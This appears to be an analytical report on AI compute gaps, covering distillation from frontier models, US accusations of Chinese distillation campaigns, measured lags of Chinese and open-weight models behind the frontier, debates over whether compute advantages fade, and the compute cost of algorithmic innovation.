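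Learning from a teacher takes less compute than discovery, partly because the teacher's developer has already run the failed experiments. The training signal is also much richer. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts. With reinforcement learning, it has to write about 50 solutions of 12,000 tokens each, or 600,000 tokens, to get a good one. The teacher supplies a good solution in 12,000 tokens. The student can also learn from answers to problems that it never solves by itself, where reinforcement learning fails.

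Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on them once takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% of peak speed could do in under three days. That is about a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1, not counting the student's pretraining. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, which would have cost $2 million at an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens.

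The compute that distillation saves is harder to estimate for general capability. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, which then matched ordinary models pretrained with several times as much compute on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and ones pretrained with orders of magnitude more on MATH. Because the savings vary so much between these two tests, they are a poor guide to general capability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

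Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. Under the logarithmic rule, a threefold saving in compute would be worth 4 to 7 ECI points, while the full tenfold gap is worth 9 to 15.

### What students learn poorly

When models are trained on a larger model's outputs, the smaller they are, the more ability they lose, and some abilities decline much faster than others. Epoch AI gives these scores for R1 and the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

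| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25% it would get by guessing. Testing only on MATH would therefore overstate how well distillation worked.

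Distillation transfers knowledge poorly, since a small model has less room to store it. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, are often worse at recalling facts, even though human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Reasoning across many kinds of environment is also hard to copy, because it usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, according to Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by Epoch AI. A follower that wants a good agent still has to build training environments and find the compute to run them.

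### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies say that these firms have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The firms allegedly access the models through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", which hide users' identities, and switch automatically to another provider when one blocks them.

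The agencies don't estimate how much capability the firms gained, and some of the details they give are inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so the data could have affected only the last stage of K3's training, unless Moonshot had earlier access. Neither problem shows that the accusation is false, but the evidence the agencies have published doesn't fully support the word "core".

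Chinese officials had answered similar complaints in July, when they met US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard AI development technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common in many countries, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

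The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. The US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) blames both distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells the models that followers copy and campaigns for tighter controls.

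On the ECI, open-weight models as a group did not get closer to the frontier after late 2024, when the agencies say the distillation campaigns were under way. They were three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026. This is only weak evidence against distillation being the main cause, because American companies such as Meta made many of the earlier open models, and because the gap might have grown without distillation. Training the same model with and without the distilled data would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment.

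### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from January to late May 2026. It took that day's best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

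Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months under a rule that didn't require them to score higher outright, and six months under one that did. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

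The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI used a method much like the ECI's on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to five fields from cybersecurity to mathematics (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

Kimi K3 looked closer to the frontier when it came out in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), found it only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. These are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The blogger projected that Moonshot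 and Z.ai would each take nearly nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April. The two lags are equal only if leader and follower improve at the same speed.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in offensive cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap was broadly unchanged by December. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks.

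| Follower and measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Chinese models, ECI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Open-weight models, AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

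China's compute deficit is large by the available measures. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Neither figure measures the compute gap between two labs. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, some of which they rent through the cloud or obtain from smugglers, and a country's compute may be spread over many sites.

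Some followers have passed labs with far more compute. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) lists MiniMax-M4 as the best Chinese model on 8 December, with an Artificial Analysis score of 47. That was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2 but above the best scores of Meta (44) and SpaceXAI (35) from earlier that month. A lab with little compute can evidently overtake one that uses a lot of compute badly, though no Chinese lab has overtaken the leaders.

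### Do benchmark scores flatter the followers?

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%. Like ratios of ECI scores, these percentages depend on where the scale starts, so they are a poor guide to how close the models are.

Lags in months avoid that problem but still depend on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its own set of tests in advance, got eight months. These are some of its results:

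| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% |

The first two gaps are small partly because the tests are nearly too easy. On the software tests, DeepSeek's model is 7 points behind on the public one and 34 behind on the private one. Easiness can't explain that difference, because GPT-5.5 scores similarly on both. PortBench may require different skills, since it involves moving programs from one language to another, but the result is also what one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks,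 so its index may understate their lag.

Kimi K3 shows a similar pattern. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. According to scaling01, the list contains no cybersecurity or serious mathematics tests, and K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% in cyber tests by the British and American institutes, while top US models averaged 76.2%. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

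Harder tests with more private questions also widened the gap between the best American and Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index. Huxiu reports that the gap grew from 4 points in January to 18 in December, and that private questions now carry 60% of the index's weight. But the change of test explains only part of the increase. In little more than a month, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

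In AISI's December test, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a four-month-old Claude model, on new simulated networks that Moonshot is very unlikely to have tuned it for. This suggests that tuning to benchmarks doesn't fully explain how close followers appear, although Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. Public benchmarks probably make followers look a few months closer than they are, but the true lag in released models still seems to be well under a year in most areas.

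The gap to unreleased models is larger than the gap to released ones. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release. scaling01 also suspects that American labs spend about a month longer on safety testing than Chinese labs do, in which case comparing release dates would understate the lag.

### The lag that a tenfold gap predicts

A lag of several months sounds too short for an actor with a tenth of the compute, but a simple calculation gives about that figure. Suppose that both actors have the same algorithms, that the leader always has ten times the follower's compute, and that effective compute grows at a constant rate g, measured in natural logarithms per year. The follower's effective compute today is a tenth of the leader's. It equals what the leader had L years ago, where

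e^(g × L) = 10, so L = ln 10 / g

If algorithmic efficiency grows 6× a year and physical compute 4.5×, then g = ln 6 + ln 4.5 = 3.30. The lag is 2.30 / 3.30 = 0.70 years, or about 8 months. If physical compute stops growing for both actors, only efficiency gains remain, so g falls to 1.79 and the lag grows to about 15 months.

Efficiency growth is uncertain, so the table gives the same calculation for other rates.

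| Efficiency growth per year | Lag if compute grows 4.5× a year | Lag if compute is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 11 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 8 months | 15 months |
| 10× | 7 months | 12 months |
| 20× | 6 months | 9 months |

The slope k isn't in the formula, but we can use it to check the growth rates. With g at 3.30, the frontier should rise 13 ECI points a year if k is 4 and 21 points if k is 6.5. The measured rise is 14, which fits the lower slope. The 13-month lag given earlier for a tenfold gap was based on the higher slope.

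CAISI measured an eight-month lag behind the frontier for DeepSeek V4 Pro, close to Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models. Such small lags are compatible with a strong link between compute and capability. When effective compute grows 27-fold a year, a tenfold compute disadvantage puts an actor only eight months behind, even if compute determines rank perfectly.

By the same formula, a four-month lag corresponds to a threefold gap in effective compute. If the real gap in compute is tenfold, followers must be making up the remaining factor of about three by other means. Epoch AI attributes a saving of roughly that size to distillation, but tuning models to benchmarks would have the same effect on the scores.

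Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. This implies that Moonshot's training was 7 to 9 times as efficient as OpenAI's had been. The field's general progress in training efficiency, at 6× a year, explains a factor of 2.3 over that time. That leaves a factor of three or four for distillation, benchmark tuning and anything Moonshot did better. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the remaining factor could easily be off by half.

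Distillation may still be important, even though the formula's result matches CAISI's eight months. In the formula, followers get every new algorithm on the day the leader finds it, which is unrealistic. Distillation may make up for the real delay, so a formula that leaves out both could still match. The formula also treats a tenfold advantage as equally valuable at every scale, which may not hold as budgets grow.

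### Why copying doesn't produce a leader

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 until at least the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese labs were always at least four months behind on it. One would expect this pattern if Chinese labs relied heavily on copying, because a model that learns only by imitating another has less to gain as its answers get closer to the other model's, and it can't learn abilities the other model lacks.

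A follower can go further with its own reinforcement learning and research. Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later, because the follower then needs only one good idea of its own. But Epoch expects compute-rich labs to find most of the big ideas, since they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

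Leaders can also make copying harder. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so followers without access couldn't query it. The US agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen data is less useful. If leaders used their best models only for internal research, followers would still know roughly what was possible, but they would have to work out how to do it themselves.

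In the lag formula, the follower's algorithms improve at 6× a year because the leader's do. Without a leader, they would improve only as fast as the follower's own research allowed. So we can't infer from the measured lags how capable Chinese models would be today without a leader to follow.

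## Does a fixed advantage in compute matter less as models grow?

In the estimates so far, a tenfold compute advantage adds the same number of index points whether the training runs are small or enormous. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the benefit of such an advantage shrinks over time, because returns to compute diminish so steeply that "meek" models, from developers with small budgets, will end up nearly as good as the best ones. If so, a large share of the world's compute would eventually bring little extra capability.

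### The Meek Models argument

Gundlach and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss and use a formula from earlier research on how loss falls with compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute in FLOP, assuming the developer splits it optimally between model size and data. The 1.7 is a floor that more compute can't lower, because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, which falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, since 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70.

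The argument compares two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The meek developer spends $1,000 on every model it ever trains. Its effective compute still grows 3.9-fold a year, because a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The frontier developer gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. After t years, the difference between their losses is:

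gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The frontier developer pulls ahead at first. But it soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty, so the gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks.

The table also shows the lead as an index gap and as a lag. The index gap is calculated from the logarithmic rule with k = 6.5. The lag is the time since the frontier developer reached the meek developer's current loss.

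| Years | Ratio of budgets | Loss gap | Index gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 8 points | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 | 28 points | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 83 points | 4.8 years |
| 15 | 200 million | 0.03 | 124 points | 7.2 years |

After 15 years, the frontier developer is spending about $200 billion per model, and the gap in loss between it and the meek developer is a sixth of its peak. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from this that the two are converging. But under the same assumptions, the meek developer is further behind than ever in index points and in years.

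They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the loss gap, which is about 13 when the gap is largest and 80 after 15 years. The increase fits their argument, although 80 tokens is only a short paragraph.

The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. An older scaling study found an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, which would put the peak about nine years in.

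The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on MMLU-Pro, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models overall. This supports convergence for people who run models on a small budget. That convergence should happen faster than convergence in training, because a tenfold fall in running costs lets a user afford a model ten times as large, which normally takes 100 times as much compute to train. For training budgets, they had to use parameter counts as a rough proxy, and the gap seemed constant or growing. They call these data inconclusive, so the claim about convergence in training depends mostly on the equation.

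### Why loss and the index disagree

In that scenario, the ratio between the two budgets keeps growing. Suppose instead that one actor always has ten times the other's effective compute, and that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05), close to the older study's curve. The larger actor's reducible loss is then 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, times the smaller actor's, which makes it 11% lower at every scale. The table sets the smaller actor's initial reducible loss at 1.

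| Growth in both actors' effective compute | Smaller actor's reducible loss | Larger actor's reducible loss | Gap | Index lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 15 points |
| Thousandfold | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 15 points |
| Millionfold | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 15 points |
| Trillionfold | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 15 points |

The gap halves with each millionfold increase, which takes about four years if effective compute grows 27-fold a year. The ratio between the losses never changes, and the index depends on that ratio. Combining the two rules gives the index in terms of the reducible loss, R, and the exponent, α:

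I = constant − (k/α) × ln(R)

Cutting R by 11% therefore adds 15 points, whether R falls from 1.00 to 0.89 or from 0.25 to 0.22.

The lead on any single test shrinks as models improve. Suppose the larger actor is 15 points ahead on Epoch AI's index. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the smaller actor scores 50% when its index equals the test's difficulty, and the larger actor scores 96%. Once both have gained another 30 points, they score 99.8% and 99.99%. The index can then separate them only if Epoch AI adds harder tests. Whether the 15-point lead remains valuable depends on whether anyone needs a model that can pass those tests.

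A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model that learns arithmetic lowers its loss on those tokens by 3. Its average loss falls by only 0.003. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let models learn things that aren't in human text.

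OpenAI's figures suggest that small differences in loss matter. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91 and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. It expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 16% of the total loss, but it would be half of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss were 0.61. Nobody has published the irreducible loss for this test. Reinforcement learning must also have contributed to the mathematical results, so the fall in loss doesn't fully explain them.

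Loss also doesn't show in advance which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### Tasks with and without a ceiling

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson have since qualified their conclusion in a paper with two other researchers, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). They prove that the gap between a meek and a frontier developer eventually vanishes on any measure of performance with an upper limit. On most measures without a limit, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than ln(ln C), which itself grows extremely slowly. The index grows with ln C, which is faster, so the gap in the index lasts.

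Their example is two software engineers who use the same coding models. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this engineer will care less about which model to use as models improve. The other wants to hand over the longest task a model can finish reliably, so will still benefit from using the better model.

The same test results can support either view. A model that is right 99.9% of the time scores only 0.9 percentage points higher than one that is right 99% of the time, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. The difference hardly matters if a person checks every answer, but it matters a lot if each mistake destroys a batch of medicine. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that analysts have to decide what they value about a capability before they can tell whether the gap in it is closing.

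### Who reaches new capabilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, drew a different lesson from falling training costs than the Meek Models paper did. They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. Large investors benefit from this too, so they can develop new capabilities while older ones spread to other actors.

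The Meek Models formula produces both effects. Suppose one useful ability appears when loss falls to 2.0 and another when it falls to 1.8. The frontier developer gets the first ability after 2.5 years, and the meek developer gets it after 4.9. The frontier developer gets the second ability four months after that, but the meek developer doesn't get it until year 10. The frontier developer therefore has the first ability to itself for 2.4 years and the second for 4.9, even though the loss gap is shrinking for most of that time.

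With a fixed tenfold advantage and steady progress, these exclusive periods would all be the same length. How much they matter depends on what models become able to do at each threshold. Pilz and colleagues point out that a language model is of little use as a chatbot until it can write coherent sentences. A small lead is valuable if only the leader has passed such a threshold, and it loses that value once the other actor passes it too. Similarly, if a model can already guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a better model may add little to the danger, so how soon others get access to such a model matters most.

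Pilz and colleagues agree that followers catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one. They disagree with the Meek Models paper about how much of AI has such a ceiling. They expected large investors to keep discovering new capabilities, partly because the largest budgets were growing fastest and partly because leading developers had stopped publishing their methods. They add that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance by building its model into products that people already use.

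The record since then fits their view better at the frontier. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched models that were several months old, while American labs have continued to reach new levels of capability first. But this evidence covers only a few years, and the Meek Models argument is about the long run.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

A long task gives a model many chances to fail. If the model fails each step independently with probability ε, it finishes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. In the table, the larger actor's model always makes half as many errors per step as the smaller actor's.

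| Error rate per step, smaller and larger actor | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 37% and 61% | 69 and 138 steps |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 90% and 95% | 693 and 1,386 steps |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 99.0% and 99.5% | 6,931 and 13,863 steps |

On the 100-step task, the larger actor's lead falls from 24 percentage points to half a point. But its model can always handle tasks twice as long as the smaller actor's model can, and the difference in length grows from 69 steps to nearly 7,000.

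Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they modelled tasks that require several correct MMLU answers in a row. The more answers a task required, the longer the frontier developer's advantage lasted. The advantage still disappeared eventually, because the number of answers was fixed.

The amount of compute needed to halve the error rate is less clear. If errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, the Chinchilla exponent implies that halving them takes about 90 times as much compute, and a tenfold advantage lengthens the tasks a model can complete by only 43%. The index suggests a much larger effect. At 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, a 15-point lead means tasks eight times as long, and even the 9 points implied by the lower slope mean tasks three or four times as long.

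Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, since it can reduce mistakes without lowering pretraining loss. Models can also notice and fix some of their own errors, but the formula treats every failed step as final. There is good evidence that more compute lets models complete longer tasks. However, the relationship between the index and time horizon comes from models released at different dates, so the size of the effect for two actors at the same date is uncertain.

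### Contests that reward only the best

In a contest, an actor's result depends on its rivals' performance as well as its own. Games provide the best evidence. Researchers found that Elo ratings in Hex, Pentago and Connect Four rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and Fogelson and colleagues report the same relationship for historical chess and Go programs. Because a difference in Elo determines the odds of winning, a fixed ratio of compute gives the same odds at any scale. If the odds were proportional to compute, an actor with ten times its rival's compute would win 91% of games, however strong both players became.

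The advantage can still disappear near perfect play, where there is nothing left to improve. It also depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer matters against humans, though it might still matter against another chess program.

Outside games, Pilz and colleagues give the examples of legal disputes, competition for audiences, and financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can take an opportunity before anyone else. These examples are plausible, but Pilz and colleagues don't measure how compute affects who wins. Luck also matters. If a government gives a contract to whichever of two models scores higher on a noisy test, a slightly better model will win not much more than half the time.

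### When an advantage fades, holds or grows

The value of a fixed advantage in compute depends on the shape of the curve that relates performance to the logarithm of compute. An actor with r times its rival's compute is always ln(r) further along the compute axis. Its lead in performance shrinks where the curve flattens, stays the same where it is straight, and grows where it steepens.

The curve flattens for tasks with a fixed standard, such as reading digits or answering a set list of exam questions. The advantage then fades if the smaller actor still benefits from better chips and shared methods. For these capabilities, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips can delay a rival but not hold it back permanently.

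The advantage holds for general capability if the logarithmic rule still applies at larger scales. It also holds in contests where the odds depend on the ratio of compute. The follower's lag in months stays constant as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate.

A fixed advantage in compute matters more as models grow if the measure is how many more hours one actor's model can work unaided than another's, because a constant ratio between task lengths becomes a larger difference as the tasks get longer. Algorithms that work better at larger scales also increase the advantage, because they favour the actor with the larger training runs.

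An actor can also increase its advantage by raising its spending faster than its rivals or by keeping its best methods secret. Even then, its lead on tasks with a ceiling will eventually disappear if its rivals' effective compute keeps growing, though this may take many years.

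## How much compute does it take to find better algorithms?

The formula for one actor's lead over another has a term for training compute and a term for methods. The terms are independent only if labs can find better methods without much compute. If finding them takes many large experiments, the lab with the most R&D compute will usually find the most, and its compute share will affect both terms. A cap on compute would then slow the capped actor's search for methods as well as shrink its training runs. If a few good researchers with a few chips can find the same methods, a cap affects only the training compute term.

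### Most R&D compute goes to exploration

Labs spend heavily on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Remainder |
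|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The remainder pays for exploration. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the training FLOP of each released model:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

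Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with an H100's speed takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu had to assume ranges for utilisation and price, so the shares of spending they estimate are rough. Exploration's share of the FLOP is probably smaller than its share of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

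A follower that learns from the leaders which ideas work should be able to run fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo. Three companies are too few to show whether followers explore less.

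The absolute amounts differ far more than the shares. OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai, and 41 times as much as MiniMax, on R&D compute other than final training runs. A rival that learned OpenAI's exact recipes could have repeated the final runs for a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget, so exploration gives a lab a large advantage only while the results stay private.

These figures measure how much compute labs choose to use, which may be much more than a discovery requires, since a lab with plenty of chips has little reason to conserve them.

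### What 36 published innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute individual discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from their predecessors.

For each innovation, Barnett made two estimates from the original research paper where it gave enough detail. The first is total FLOP, the sum of the training compute for every model in the paper, including variants trained to check which parts of a method matter. The second is the combined peak speed of the hardware. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak could repeat all of those experiments in three and a half hours.

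Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP. They are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to show that the results were equally good. Some still needed a lot of hardware to test. ZeRO, a method for spreading the data structures used in training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. Researchers could have developed about half with only eight H100s, or with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. A cap on an actor's share of compute would normally allow far more than eight chips. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American labs, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at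 the end of 2025.

The compute needed to find better algorithms is rising, however. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold (1.4 to 2.8). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, about a month's work for that many chips. Barnett thinks compute caps at this level could slow progress. But at the same rate of growth, the median wouldn't reach 100,000 H100s until about 2034.

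The counts probably understate how much compute it takes to discover better algorithms, because papers omit most failed ideas and much of the later testing at larger scale. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that labs use a great deal of compute on both. But researchers under a cap would have planned their experiments more carefully, so some innovations that exceeded the cap might have been possible within it. The list also leaves out post-training and everything that closed labs keep secret.

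A count of innovations also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the efficiency gain or very little of it. Barnett leaves this to future work.

### Methods that show their value only at scale

Research at the University of Chicago's XLab suggests that the algorithmic advances that can be found with little compute are less valuable than those that need a lot. Josephson and four colleagues sorted advances into two groups (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Compute-independent advances help at small scale and keep helping as models grow. Compute-dependent advances help only with a lot of compute, and do little for small models or even make them worse.

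The team trained a small version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters, with and without several of these methods, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss without each one. Three compute-independent methods together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. They were layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range; rotary embeddings, which encode word order; and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the model's main calculations. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, did not make training more efficient.

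Josephson estimates that the Transformer brings a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the total historical gain. That percentage depends on how one divides gains that multiply. On a logarithmic scale, a 50-fold gain from the Transformer would account for 76% of the combined gain, and a 3.5-fold gain from the other three methods would account for 24%. Josephson also notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so the result comes largely from one invention.

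Barnett estimates that inventing the Transformer took less compute than many university groups now have. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues could observe that growth in models with under 30 million parameters. An actor with very little compute could therefore discover a method that is most valuable to actors with enormous training runs.

Multi-query attention is a better example for Josephson's view. Its inventor tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a major problem, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. A lab limited to small models could have had the idea and seen no reason to use it. Labs may often need little compute to come up with many ideas, but much more to tell which ones will still work in a large run.

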